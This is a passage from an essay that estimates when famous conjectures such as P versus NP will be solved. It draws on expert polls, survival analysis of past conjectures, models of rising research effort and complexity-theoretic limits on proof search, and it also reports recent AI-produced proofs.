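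Many instead based their estimates on how long the problem had been open. Steven Skiena of Stony Brook said in 2012 that a reasonable way to estimate when a rare event will happen is to double the time that has passed without it. Counting from 1972, he got 2052. Clyde Kruskal of the University of Maryland had reached 2036 in much the same way for the first poll. He kept that answer in the second poll so that he could be wrong only once, although the method would then have given him 2056.

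Each year without a proof moves Skiena's predicted date two years later, so by 2026 his rule gives 2080. Sipser's date moves one year later, because his rule always adds 25 years to the current date, and Kruskal keeps his original date. Skiena's rule is the only one in which a long wait so far is evidence of a long wait to come.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, gave the clearest forecast based on a constant rate. He expected the solution to need one stunning idea. In 2012 he guessed that the problem had a half-life of 30 years, which means an annual chance of about 2.3%, and said he would assume a longer half-life if it was still open in 2300. Fortnow gave a similar answer in 2019, saying that the event followed a Poisson distribution, so he would always say 50 years. In such a model, "50 years" describes a rate and doesn't predict a solution around 2069. If he meant the average wait,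 the model gives about a 2% chance of a solution in any given year and a better than even chance within 35 years.

Such numbers are hard to keep consistent. In 2002, Robert Tarjan of Princeton estimated the half-life at 25 to 50 more years but said he wouldn't bet on a solution before 2100. A constant half-life in that range would give a 74% to 93% chance of a solution before 2100. Perhaps he expected the half-life to lengthen, or was much less sure of it than his estimate suggests.

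Peter Shor, known for his quantum algorithm for factoring numbers, gave dates to convey that he didn't know when the problem would be solved. In 2012 he said 30 years, and compared the problem to fusion power, which people have predicted to be 30 years away for decades. In 2019 he chose 2050–2059 and explained that nobody can see more than 30 years ahead, so he meant only that he didn't expect a solution sooner. So at least one of the nine answers for the 2050s was not a prediction that the problem would be solved in that decade.

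A few people based their arguments on how much effort was going into the problem. Hal Gabow of the University of Colorado chose 2018–2029 because he thought too many smart people were working on it for it to stay unsolved. In the 2002 poll, Ken Regan of the University at Buffalo predicted a solution between 2030 and 2040. He estimated that thirty-odd years of modern research contained as many hours of thought as the three centuries spent on Fermat's last theorem. An anonymous respondent to the same poll saw only a handful of people making a serious effort. More hours help only if somebody knows what to work on, so Fortnow's and Klapper's complaint applies here too.

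Gasarch replied to Gabow by asking whether the same reasoning meant that somebody would soon solve the Riemann hypothesis. Somebody solved it seven years later, but with an AI system and when hardly anyone in the field was working on it.

Hope also influenced some of the answers. Benoit Razet hoped for a solution within 50 years because he wanted to see it in his lifetime. In 2012, Jeremy Hurwitz estimated a 50% chance of a proof within about 70 years, and admitted that this might be partly unfounded optimism, since it gave him even odds of living to see one. Armstrong and Sotala did not find this effect in predictions of AI, where dates did not cluster around the predictors' expected deaths. Hurwitz's comment shows that the effect can occur, but two comments are too few to show how often it does.

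### The few who expected machines to do it

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, predicted in 2002 that a proof would come by 2020 with heavy help from computers, and in 2012 he moved the date to 2030. By 2019 some respondents expected machines to do more than help. Ryan Krusinga thought the solution would come sooner than people expected because of advances in AI, and Tom Schaefer leaned towards a machine solving it on its own. Oliver Friedman expected a neural network to find a proof that people could check step by step, but with no intuition for why it was true. Bogdan Grechuk thought a mathematician's role in twenty years would be to press a button and see whether a proof came out. Gasarch doubted that a computer would solve P versus NP.

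The date of a solution could depend heavily on what machines could do, but hardly anyone else mentioned machines when explaining a date. Gowers came close in 2012, when he remarked that there might well have been great progress in automating how people solve mathematical problems by the time somebody resolved P versus NP. But he was discussing whether the solution would still be useful, and he didn't adjust his half-life of 30 years for that progress.

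By 2026, specialists were taking AI into account, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. Fortnow, whose forecast in *Respect the P v NP Problem* covered both people and machines, argued that a proof that P ≠ NP has to rule out infinitely many algorithms, including ones that work in ways nobody would think of. A commenter replied that Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, also rules out infinitely many algorithms and is still simple. The commenter suggested that the shortest proof of P ≠ NP might combine ideas from three or four distant areas of mathematics, and that AI could help because no person knows all of them well enough.

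### Three sages at 3 a.m.

Someone can be nearly certain that P ≠ NP and also nearly certain that a proof is centuries away. In 2019 Gasarch tried to find out which belief was stronger by posing a scenario only to people who believed P ≠ NP. Three experts whose views they respect knock on their door at 3 a.m., tell them that somebody has resolved the problem, and leave without saying which way. Gasarch asked what they would then believe.

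The news should count in favour of P = NP, because one clever algorithm would prove it and might appear suddenly. Most people thought a proof of P ≠ NP needed mathematics that didn't exist yet. In 2002, Marius Zimand of Towson State expected a proof within ten years if P = NP, but not for at least a hundred if P ≠ NP.

Bayes' rule shows how the two beliefs combine. Let p be your probability that P ≠ NP before the knock. Let a be the chance that somebody would have found a proof by now if P ≠ NP, and b the same chance if P = NP. After the knock, the odds in favour of P ≠ NP are

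p/(1 − p) × a/b

Suppose you are 95% sure that P ≠ NP, which is odds of 19 to 1, and then learn that the question has been settled, but not which way. If a proof was ten times as likely to have been found by now under P = NP as under P ≠ NP, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1, and P ≠ NP is still more likely. If it was fifty times as likely, the odds fall to 0.38 to 1, and P = NP is more likely.

Of the 89 people who answered, 72 stayed with P ≠ NP and 17 switched to P = NP. Gasarch was surprised that so few switched, because he would have done so himself. He was sure that P ≠ NP, but even more sure that nobody was close to proving it. He said he would cancel his credit cards, since a practical method for solving NP problems would break the encryption that protects them.

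The 72 didn't necessarily think a proof was close. Someone who is 99.9% sure that P ≠ NP would stay with that answer even if they thought a proof was hundreds of times as likely to have turned up if P = NP. Gasarch's wording also hinted at the answer by naming three complexity theorists who all believe P ≠ NP, and leaving the messenger unnamed would have made a cleaner test. Fortnow answered that such people would have proved P ≠ NP, whereas three specialists in algorithms might have proved P = NP. András Salamon said he would have switched if the visitors had been well-known researchers who take P = NP seriously.

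Across the polls, the share of respondents who believed P ≠ NP rose from 61% to 83% and then 88%, while the median date they predicted for a solution moved decades further away and then closer again. Growing agreement about the answer did not mean that experts expected a proof sooner.

Experts can also agree on an answer that is wrong. In his introduction to the 2012 poll, the column's editor Lane Hemaspaandra listed three beliefs about the power of different kinds of computation that most theorists had once held and that others had since proved false. In 2012 Hurwitz and Ryan O'Donnell both said they believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3SAT, a standard NP problem about logical formulas, needs time exponential in the size of the input. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that an OpenAI model disproved this in October 2026 by finding an algorithm that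 runs slightly faster than exponential time.

### Can anyone date a discovery?

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who answered the second poll, objected to the question of when P versus NP would be resolved. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, he cited the physicist David Deutsch's argument that nobody can make decent probabilistic predictions about an event to the extent that it depends on knowledge nobody has yet. A proof of P ≠ NP would depend almost entirely on such knowledge. Aaronson therefore said he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the number of years, which could be decades, centuries or millennia. He suggested asking instead whether people would find a proof before they wiped themselves out or superintelligent cyborgs overtook them, and, if cyborgs did overtake them, whether the cyborgs would find one.

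Nobody can describe a future discovery in detail without already having made it, but people can still estimate its timing, because they can estimate how often something happens without knowing what the next case will look like. Gowers did this when he guessed a half-life for an idea he couldn't describe. Deutsch's argument doesn't settle whether past conjectures give a usable rate for P versus NP, which is a statistical question.

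Aaronson's own answer, "decades, centuries, millennia", is also a forecast. If it means equal chances of a proof in 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000, then the chance of a proof within a century is one in three. Gowers's half-life gives about 90% for the same period. The two forecasts differ most on very long waits. A wait of over a thousand years is practically impossible under Gowers's model but has a one-in-three chance under Aaronson's.

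The objection is strongest where there is no known route to a solution. In a comment under his answers, Aaronson pointed out that Wiles shut himself away to work on Fermat's last theorem only after others had connected it to a larger theory. Nobody had made a similar discovery for P versus NP by showing that some more approachable statement would be enough to settle it. Aaronson reasonably predicted that if all the world's complexity theorists worked on the problem in isolation for twenty years, they would produce interesting ideas but nothing close to a proof. He evidently thought people could tell that a problem wasn't ready to be solved, even if they couldn't say when it would be.

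Gasarch's forecasts for another problem, the Unique Games Conjecture, show that predicted dates can be badly wrong even when there is no obvious obstacle to a proof. The conjecture is, roughly, that for many optimization problems even a good approximate answer is hard to find. In 2019 he noted that there were no known barriers to proving it. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reviews his forecasts. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011 and was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026 and was right. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI published a proof that October. His forecast was worst just before the proof because the amount and kind of research effort had changed and he was still judging by the old pace.

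Aaronson's objection does not support the argument that hard open problems imply slow AI progress in mathematics. If nobody can tell whether P versus NP will take decades or millennia to resolve, an expert's prediction of "not for a century" is no more reliable than Krusinga's "sooner than people think".

Aaronson became more willing to forecast once he had evidence from related problems. In his 2011 answers he had feared that even VP versus VNP, an easier algebraic relative of P versus NP, would need insights from books nobody had written yet. VP versus VNP asks whether the permanent, a function of a table of numbers, is much harder to compute than the similar-looking determinant. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI proofs that it is, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A day later OpenAI published a proof that multiplying large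 matrices takes substantially more steps than the matrices have entries. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote him as saying he now felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

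Eight days after Aaronson's post, Fortnow told his blog readers not to expect an AI solution soon. In June he had suggested that anyone who wanted to try should start with something far simpler, such as showing that no algorithm solves SAT, the general version of 3SAT, in a number of steps proportional to the square of the input's length. He expected those attempts to fail too, so a proof would be a clear sign that he had been too pessimistic.

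## How long have famous conjectures taken, and does that predict the rest?

Several of Gasarch's respondents guessed when P versus NP would be settled from how long other famous problems had taken. Researchers have tried three times to make such estimates from data, by recording the date of each conjecture and the date of its resolution. Premises 1.1 (famous conjectures wait for decades) and 1.2 (the past rate will continue) depend on such records.

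### Eighteen solved problems

In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland wrote in New Scientist that P versus NP had roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. They had taken 18 solved problems, noted how many years each had taken, and drawn a curve of the share solved within any given time, according to Hisano and Sornette's 2012 paper, *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* recounts that Stephen Cook introduced the problem on 4 May 1971, so it would be 53 years old in 2024. The forecast was presumably based on about half of the 18 problems having been solved within 53 years.

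A reader objected on the magazine's website that the method looked only at solved problems. Leaving out open problems makes waits look too short. Suppose mathematicians stated 100 conjectures fifty years ago, each with a 1% chance of being solved per year, so that the true average wait is 100 years. By now they would have solved about 39, and the average wait for those would be about 23 years instead of 100, because any conjecture that needs more than fifty years would still be open.

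The remedy is to count every year a problem was open, whether or not anyone eventually solved it. The 39 solved conjectures were open for a total of about 900 years, and the other 61 for about 3,050. That makes 39 solutions in 3,950 years, or about 1% a year, which is the correct rate.

### Counting the open problems as well

In the 2020 AI Impacts study, Bergal used the Kaplan-Meier method to include conjectures that were still open. Medical researchers use this method when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. An open conjecture counts as unsolved for as long as it has been open, then drops out of the calculation.

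Suppose mathematicians have solved three of five conjectures, after 10, 40 and 90 years, and the other two are still open after 30 and 60 years.

- All five were open for at least 10 years, and one fell at that point, so the share still open drops to 4/5.
- Only three were open for at least 40 years, and one of those fell at 40. The share drops to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%.
- Only one was open for 90 years, and it fell then, so the share drops to zero.

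With only the three solved conjectures, the share still open after 40 years would be 33% instead of 53%.

The drop to zero at the end happens whenever the conjecture with the longest wait has been solved, so it doesn't mean that every conjecture is solved within 90 years. In the AI Impacts data the drop came at 750 years, and Bergal had to leave that point out when fitting a curve because the spreadsheet function would not accept a zero.

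The fitted curve has a half-life of 117 years, which means an annual chance of about 0.6% and an average wait of 169 years. Bergal's summary rounds the half-life to "about 100 years". Hisano and Sornette also got 100 years, but as an average wait, which corresponds to a half-life of 69 years, so the two studies agree less closely than they seem to.

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that problems whose records end early, while they are still open, are about as hard as those followed for longer. Most of these records end early because the conjectures are recent, so the method assumes here that recent conjectures are about as hard as old ones, which nobody can check while the recent ones are open.

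### Sixty solved, 84 open

Hisano and Sornette started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and tried to date each from its original source. They dropped 16 they couldn't date, which left 144. By January 2012, mathematicians had settled 60 of these and 84 were still open.

The main difficulty was that the number of conjectures had risen by about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population, which Hisano and Sornette used as a rough stand-in for the number of mathematicians. At that pace, people state about seven times as many conjectures a year as they did a century earlier. Most conjectures on such a list are therefore young, and few are old enough to have taken 150 years to solve, even if solutions often take that long. If conjectures actually take 100 years to solve on average, the solved ones on the list will have taken only about 33 years on average.

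Hisano and Sornette got their rate of 1% a year by simulating lists of conjectures and comparing them with the real one. A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose there are S solved and O open conjectures, and both numbers grow by a share g each year. The number of new solutions in a year is gS, but it is also λO, so

λ = g × S/O

The target ratio in the simulations was 42 solved conjectures to 80 open ones, apparently what was left after Hisano and Sornette removed all waits under 20 years. With g at 2%, that ratio gives a rate λ of 1.05%. The full list of 60 solved and 84 open gives 1.4%, so the choice of which conjectures to leave out changes the rate by about a third.

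The data also can't show whether the rate is constant. Hisano and Sornette tried four families of curves and found no significant differences in fit, so they preferred the simplest, a constant rate. Another was the lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. For a new conjecture, the two curves give similar median waits of 69 and 67 years. But for a conjecture that has been open for 300 years, the chance of a solution in the next century is 63% with the constant rate and only about 36% with the lognormal curve. Hisano and Sornette caution in their abstract that the data are too few and the process too unsteady for a meaningful conclusion.

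### What chance did P versus NP have?

Hisano and Sornette nevertheless ended with a best guess, a 41% chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024. With λ at 0.01 and 53 years from 1971 to 2024,

1 − e^(−0.53) = 0.41

The 41% figure is the chance, as of 1971, of a solution within 53 years. By publication in 2012, 41 of those years had passed without one. In a constant-rate model, the elapsed years don't affect the chance of a later solution, so the chance for the remaining twelve was 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. A reader in 2012 who took 41% as the chance for those twelve years would have overestimated it by a factor of almost four.

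They wrote that they combined the 1% rate with growth in the number of mathematicians. But if that growth had raised the chance of a solution by 2% each year, the result would not have been 41%.

| Assumption | Chance by 2024, seen from 1971 | Chance by 2024, seen from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 41% | 11% |
| 1% in 1971, then rising 2% a year | 61% | 27% |
| Rising 2% a year and reaching 1% in 2012 | 34% | 13% |

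Only the first row matches. In their simulations, a larger population states more conjectures but doesn't solve each one faster, so population growth affects the forecast only through their estimate of λ.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting from 1956, when Kurt Gödel raised the question in a letter to John von Neumann, gives 49%, almost the same as the New Scientist figure. The problem was still open at the end of 2024, but this hardly counts against either forecast, since both gave that outcome at least an even chance.

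### Which conjectures get onto a list?

Conjectures proved within a year or two seldom become famous, so lists of famous conjectures contain too few of them. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their data lacked many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to prove. Bergal noted that people may remember a conjecture because it was especially hard. Both biases make conjectures in general appear to take longer to prove than they do.

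The effect could be large. At a rate of 1% a year, 60 solutions correspond to about 6,000 years, added up across all the problems while they were open. If the list had missed another 60 conjectures that each took ten years, the true rate would be 120 solutions in 6,600 years, or 1.8% a year. But this correction would not make P versus NP look any easier, because it had already been open for more than ten years, and conjectures solved within ten years are not evidence of how likely a problem is to be solved after that.

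Bergal also described a bias in the other direction. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and leaving out forgotten open problems would make waits look too short. Nobody has measured how many conjectures either bias leaves out. A historian could do so by tracking every conjecture stated in a few journals in, say, 1950.

### Does a long wait predict a longer one?

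In a constant-rate model, a problem's age doesn't predict how much longer it will stay open. Lipton and Regan (2019) pointed out in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* that this conflicts with a well-known rule for predicting lifespans.

The rule comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's existence, so there was a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half. In that case, the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, or between a third of its current age and three times its current age. It came down 20 years later. By the same reasoning, something of age t has a 1/(1 + Y) chance of lasting at least Y × t more years, so it has a 75% chance of lasting at least another t/3 and a 50% chance of lasting at least another t.

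If an open problem has a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, it has a 75% chance of still being open in about 29 years. Under Gott's rule, a problem that has been open for t years has a 75% chance of still being open after another t/3 years. The two estimates match when t is 87, and Gott's rule gives the longer wait for older problems. This crossover depends on the choice of 75%. It is 69 years if we compare medians, and about 100 if we compare the chance of a solution in the coming year.

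Lipton and Regan also give a crossover of 43 years, based on a 2% solution rate that seemed to fit even better once short waits were removed. This looks like a misreading, because the 2% curve in Hisano and Sornette's graph shows the limit that growth in the number of conjectures places on the data, not a solution rate.

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, applied Gott's rule to a woman celebrating her 50th birthday and found that it gave her a one-in-three chance of living past 150, because the rule uses only her age and ignores what we know about how long people live. The rule also contradicts what physicists know about atoms that decay at a known constant rate, and Gott conceded that it applies only when the rate is unknown. Caves instead starts with what we know about typical durations and then rules out those shorter than the present age.

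Another difficulty with applying the rule to open problems is that it assumes people hear of a problem at a random point in its life, whereas specialists tend to hear of it when it is new. Regan heard of P versus NP in 1979, when it was eight years old, and the rule would have given a 75% chance of a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of it within months of Cook's paper, so by the rule he should have expected a solution almost at once.

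The two models are easier to reconcile if conjectures differ in difficulty. Suppose half have a 3% chance of being solved each year and half have a 0.3% chance. The average chance in the first year is 1.65%. After a century, about 5% of the easy ones and 74% of the hard ones are still open, so hard ones make up 94% of what remains. The average chance has therefore dropped to 0.46%, even though no conjecture has become harder.

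*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) proves a general version of this, in which each thing has a constant but unknown rate of ending. If every rate from zero up to some maximum is equally likely at first, the estimated annual chance of ending for something that has lasted a long time t approaches 1/t, as in Gott's rule. The effect fades if the rate can't be arbitrarily close to zero. In the example above, the estimated chance never falls below 0.3%, however old the problem is.

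How much a long wait should lower the estimate depends on how unsure we were at the start. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* gives a formula for this. With moderate initial uncertainty, a first-year chance of 1/N falls to 1/(N + n) after n years without success. Davidson was forecasting human-level AI, and one of his four comparisons was the AI Impacts data on conjectures, which he converted to a chance of 1/170 a year. He thought this comparison had the best data of the four but was the least informative about AI. The formula suits conjectures better than it suits human-level AI. The table compares the three methods at the start of 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis was 166 years old and P versus NP nearly 55.

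| Method | Riemann hypothesis, chance in 2026 | P versus NP, chance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% a year | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gott's rule | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Davidson's formula, starting from 1/170 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

All three put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at 1% or less, and the proof came that November. That could be luck, but all three also assume that work on each problem continues much as before, and that assumption may have been wrong.

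### What if research effort rises?

D. Bolton had raised this objection in New Scientist in February 2011. As Hisano and Sornette summarize it, the distribution of past waits can predict future ones only if the process stays the same, but mathematics has gained many more people, more accumulated knowledge, computers and the internet.

Even if all this made problems easier to solve, a constant rate could still fit the past because the number of conjectures may have grown about as fast as the population. If there are twice as many mathematicians and twice as many open problems, the effort per problem stays the same. The rate may in fact have risen, since in Hisano and Sornette's fits the number of solutions grew by 3.5% a year and the number of conjectures by only 2%. But people may also remember recent solutions better, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, we can learn little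 from the historical record about what happens when effort per problem suddenly rises tenfold or a hundredfold.

The simplest assumption is that the annual chance is proportional to research effort. Multiplying effort by k then multiplies λ by k and divides the median wait by k.

| Effort, relative to the past | Median wait at 1% a year | Median wait from the AI Impacts half-life | Chance within ten years at 1% a year |
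|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 years | 117 years | 10% |
| 10 | 7 years | 12 years | 63% |
| 100 | 8 months | 14 months | over 99.9% |

The difference between the two studies' historical rates (λ) matters far less here than the assumed increase in effort (k). At either rate, someone who expects a hundredfold increase in effort should expect a typical famous conjecture to be resolved within a year or so.

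Rising effort can also break the rule that old problems last longest. Ord showed that the rule still holds, in a weaker form, if the chance of an ending rises as a fixed power of time, such as its square, but not if it rises exponentially. So if effort per problem doubled every year or two, a problem's age would be a poor reason to expect it to stay open much longer.

### When does more effort stop helping?

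Proportional scaling is a strong assumption, and it can fail because people duplicate each other's work. A hundred groups who have read the same papers will often try the same approach. If useful effort grows only as the square root of total effort, then ten times the effort cuts the median wait from 69 years to 22, a hundred times cuts it to seven years, and ten thousand times cuts it to eight months. Copies of a single AI system could duplicate each other's work even more than people do, unless somebody makes them try different approaches.

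More effort may also fail because a tool is missing. In a comment on Lipton and Regan's post, Ivan Gusev complained that waiting times leave out the state of the available tools. He expected the chance of a solution to jump when a new tool arrived and then fade. Suppose a problem needs a tool nobody has, and the tool has a 1% chance of appearing each year, no matter how many people work on the problem. Then the median wait for a solution is at least 69 years, even with unlimited effort on the problem itself.

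This is a good argument against assigning a thousand more specialists to P versus NP. It is weaker when effort rises across all of mathematics, because mathematical research also produces the tools used to solve such problems. More people working only on 2^√2 might never have found Pólya's theorem, but more work on functions in general would probably have produced it sooner.

The total effort a problem needs is also unclear. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt considered problems whose difficulty we can't estimate even to within a factor of ten, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He modeled such a problem as needing a fixed but unknown amount of effort, equally likely to fall in any doubling within a wide range. Suppose a problem needs between one and a thousand times the effort people have spent on it so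 far. Raising the total to ten times the past effort then gives a one-in-three chance of solving it, and raising it to a hundred times gives a two-in-three chance.

In this model, each extra unit of work achieves less than the one before, but working k times as fast still solves the problem in 1/k of the time, because the total work required is the same. If fifty years of work have gone into a problem, working a hundred times as fast would match that total in six months. This estimate assumes that the new work is as good as the old, and even a very large number of poor attempts may achieve less than a single good one.

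Finally, some steps have to come in order. Cotton-Barratt warned that a single sub-question may account for nearly all of a problem's difficulty, so solving the others may bring people little closer to a solution. Davidson found that when several goals must follow one another, early success becomes much less likely. For example, suppose a proof needs five steps in sequence, each taking 20 years on average. The average wait is still 100 years, but the chance of finishing within ten years is about 0.02%, compared with 10% in the constant-rate model.

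If every step then goes ten times faster, the chance of finishing within ten years rises to 56%. So even when a problem looks hopeless at the old pace, a long period without success is weak evidence of what faster work would achieve. But adding people may not make each step faster. A second team can't start on step two until somebody has finished step one, and if each step takes at least a year of thinking, the proof takes at least five years no matter how many teams there are. Faster workers could shorten the year each step takes.

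Waiting times can't measure any of these three obstacles, because the obstacles concern a change in effort that hasn't happened before. Such a change is easier to detect in a list of many problems than in a single problem. At 1% a year, nine or ten of Hisano and Sornette's 84 open conjectures should have been solved between 2012 and 2024, or fewer than one in a typical year. Six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were still open after Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture. If each had an independent 1% chance of being solved each year, the chance that two or more would be solved in a given two-year period was about one in 180. By December 2026, AI systems had settled two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier-Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

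## Do theorems about computation show that finding proofs stays hard for machines?

Unlike forecasts based on waiting times or expert opinion, the argument from theorems doesn't depend on how much work people have put into a problem. Dean and Naibo used it to conclude that resolving open questions will stay difficult for computers "for essentially the same reason it is difficult for humans".

### Turning open questions into a decision problem

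Dean and Naibo treat finding proofs as a central goal of mathematics, but they accept that computers will do more and more of the calculating, checking and conjecturing. The premise that needs defending is that the theory of computation measures how hard it is to find a proof.

That theory classifies decision problems, which are infinite families of yes-or-no questions. One example is the problem of whether a given whole number is prime. Dean and Naibo put mathematics into this form by fixing axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics, such as the usual axioms of set theory, and asking whether a given statement follows from them. Whether the Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms is one case of this problem, just as whether 667,071 is prime is one case of the problem about primes.

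One objection is that mathematicians care about truth, not about what follows from a chosen list of axioms. Dean and Naibo reply that deciding which statements of arithmetic are true is far harder than deciding which are provable, so aiming for truth would only make a machine's task harder. Another objection is that mathematicians write informal proofs. They reply that finding the idea usually takes much more work than filling in the missing steps. This is plausible, but it is based on experience with human proofs, and no theorem supports it.

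### Why no program can decide every case

A computer could write out every string of symbols in order of length and check whether each one proves a given statement from a fixed set of axioms. If the statement has a proof, the computer will eventually find it. If not, the computer will run forever, and someone watching can't tell from the search whether a proof is still to come. It could search for a refutation at the same time, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that such axioms, if they are consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, leave some statements neither proved nor refuted.

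In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no cleverer method avoids this. Turing's proof concerns the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program stops when run on its own code. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on its input and does the opposite of what H outputs, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own code, H's output about D is wrong, so H can't exist.

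Statements of arithmetic can describe programs. If a program stops, the record of its run amounts to a proof that it stops, and sound axioms don't prove that a program stops if it runs forever. A method for deciding which statements are provable would therefore also decide which programs stop, which is impossible. Logicians call such problems undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

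Undecidability applies only to infinite families of questions. For the Riemann hypothesis alone, either a one-line program that prints "provable" or one that prints "not provable" gives the right answer. In 2024 nobody knew which program was right, but Church and Turing's theorem concerns only whether a correct program exists.

### Why blind search takes so long

Even when a method exists, it may take too long to be useful. James Lighthill made this point in a 1973 report on the state of AI, using the term "combinatorial explosion". If each step of a proof offers two choices, there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n steps. A computer a million times faster can then handle proofs only about 20 steps longer, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Lighthill wrote that the explosion had rapidly cancelled out "any advantages from increase in computer power".

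A year later, Michael Rabin supported this worry with a theorem he had proved with Michael Fischer. It concerns Presburger arithmetic, which consists of the statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger had shown in 1930 that an algorithm can decide all of them. Fischer and Rabin showed that every such algorithm is hopelessly slow on some of them. For some constant c, and for every length n beyond a certain point, there is a statement of length n that takes the algorithm more than

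2^(2^(cn))

steps. If c were 0.1, a statement of 50 symbols could take about four billion steps, and one of 100 symbols a number of steps with 309 digits. Some true statements also have no proof shorter than roughly this, so even a perfect guesser couldn't write one down.

Rabin suspected that short statements would be out of reach "very often, perhaps even almost always". The theorem only guarantees at least one very hard statement of each length. It doesn't show that most statements are hard, or that the hard ones interest anyone.

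A more realistic question is whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length. A computer can always answer this by trying every candidate, but *Automatability*, by the complexity theorist de Rezende, lists results showing that the question is NP-complete for some standard systems of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, so a fast algorithm for one would prove that P = NP. For some stronger systems, a fast general method of finding reasonably short proofs would also break the widely used encryption method RSA.

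These results apply to modern AI too. Dean and Naibo point out that the chips that run neural networks do many multiplications at once, but the chip's design fixes the number. This speeds up a search by a fixed factor, but the search time still grows exponentially. Their premises therefore hold for the general problem of deciding what is provable, though it is much less clear whether that is the problem that matters.

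### Three problems that machines helped to solve

By 2024, computers had already settled some open questions, and Dean and Naibo examined three examples to see whether they counted against the argument.

In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations imply all the usual laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Steve Winker later proved by hand that they do if they imply that some x and y satisfy "x or y = x". In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found such a pair, along with a 13-line derivation. The successful run took eight days and made 2.6 million attempts at rewriting equations, after weeks of failed runs with other settings. In *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, Gowers counted this as a notable success but called progress in general disappointing, since many problems that a fairly good undergraduate could solve were far beyond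 the best programs.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, for which Ronald Graham offered $100, concerns whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. It asks whether, for some large enough n, every way of coloring the numbers from 1 to n red or blue must leave some triple all one color. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues showed that the smallest such n is 7,825. They translated the question into a formula of propositional logic with 3,745 variables. Checking every possibility separately would have meant about 10¹¹²⁷ cases, but their program ruled out huge groups of cases at a time. It still used more than four years of processor time, and the resulting proof takes up over 200 terabytes.

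The cap set problem is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. In one version, each point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around the edges of the grid. The largest known set had 496 points. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a language model to write short programs that ranked the points. A separate program added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. The best ranking programs went back to the model as examples to improve on. After about 2.5 million rounds, this produced a set of 512 points.

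Dean and Naibo describe all three methods as brute-force search, in which a program generates candidates and tests each one. They argue that the searches were general-purpose, didn't draw on the mathematical content of the problem, and went through far more steps than a person could follow.

This description fits EQP much better than it fits the work on cap sets. There are about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible sets of points, so 2.5 million rounds covered practically none of them. Something must have steered the search towards good ones. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that such searches succeeded after covering only a tiny part of the possibilities, and they ask whether this was luck. If it wasn't, the number of possibilities is a poor predictor of how long a well-steered search will take.

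### The logical form of a statement

They also argue that the statements these methods settled were logically simple. Logicians classify statements about whole numbers by how the words "some" and "every" alternate in them. A property is checkable if a computer can test it for any given number in finite time.

| Form | Examples | What testing numbers can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Some n has a checkable property (Σ₁) | Boolean Pythagorean triples | Prove the statement if it is true |
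| Every n has a checkable property (Π₁) | Goldbach's conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis | Refute the statement if it is false |
| For every n there is an m such that the two have a checkable property (Π₂) | There are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2; P ≠ NP | Neither |

The statement about Pythagorean triples has the "some n" form because a computer can check all of the finitely many ways to color the numbers up to n. P ≠ NP has the "for every n there is an m" form because it means that for every program with a polynomial time limit, there is an input on which it fails.

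The Riemann hypothesis is originally about complex numbers, so it isn't obvious that it belongs in this table. Turing found a version of the "for every n there is an m" form, and in the 1950s Georg Kreisel found one of the simpler "every n" form. Jeffrey Lagarias later gave a version that is easy to state. Let σ(n) be the sum of the numbers that divide n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n,

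σ(n) ≤ H + e^H · log H

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3. A computer can check any other n in the same way. If the hypothesis is false, such checks will eventually find a number that breaks the rule, but if it is true, they will go on forever.

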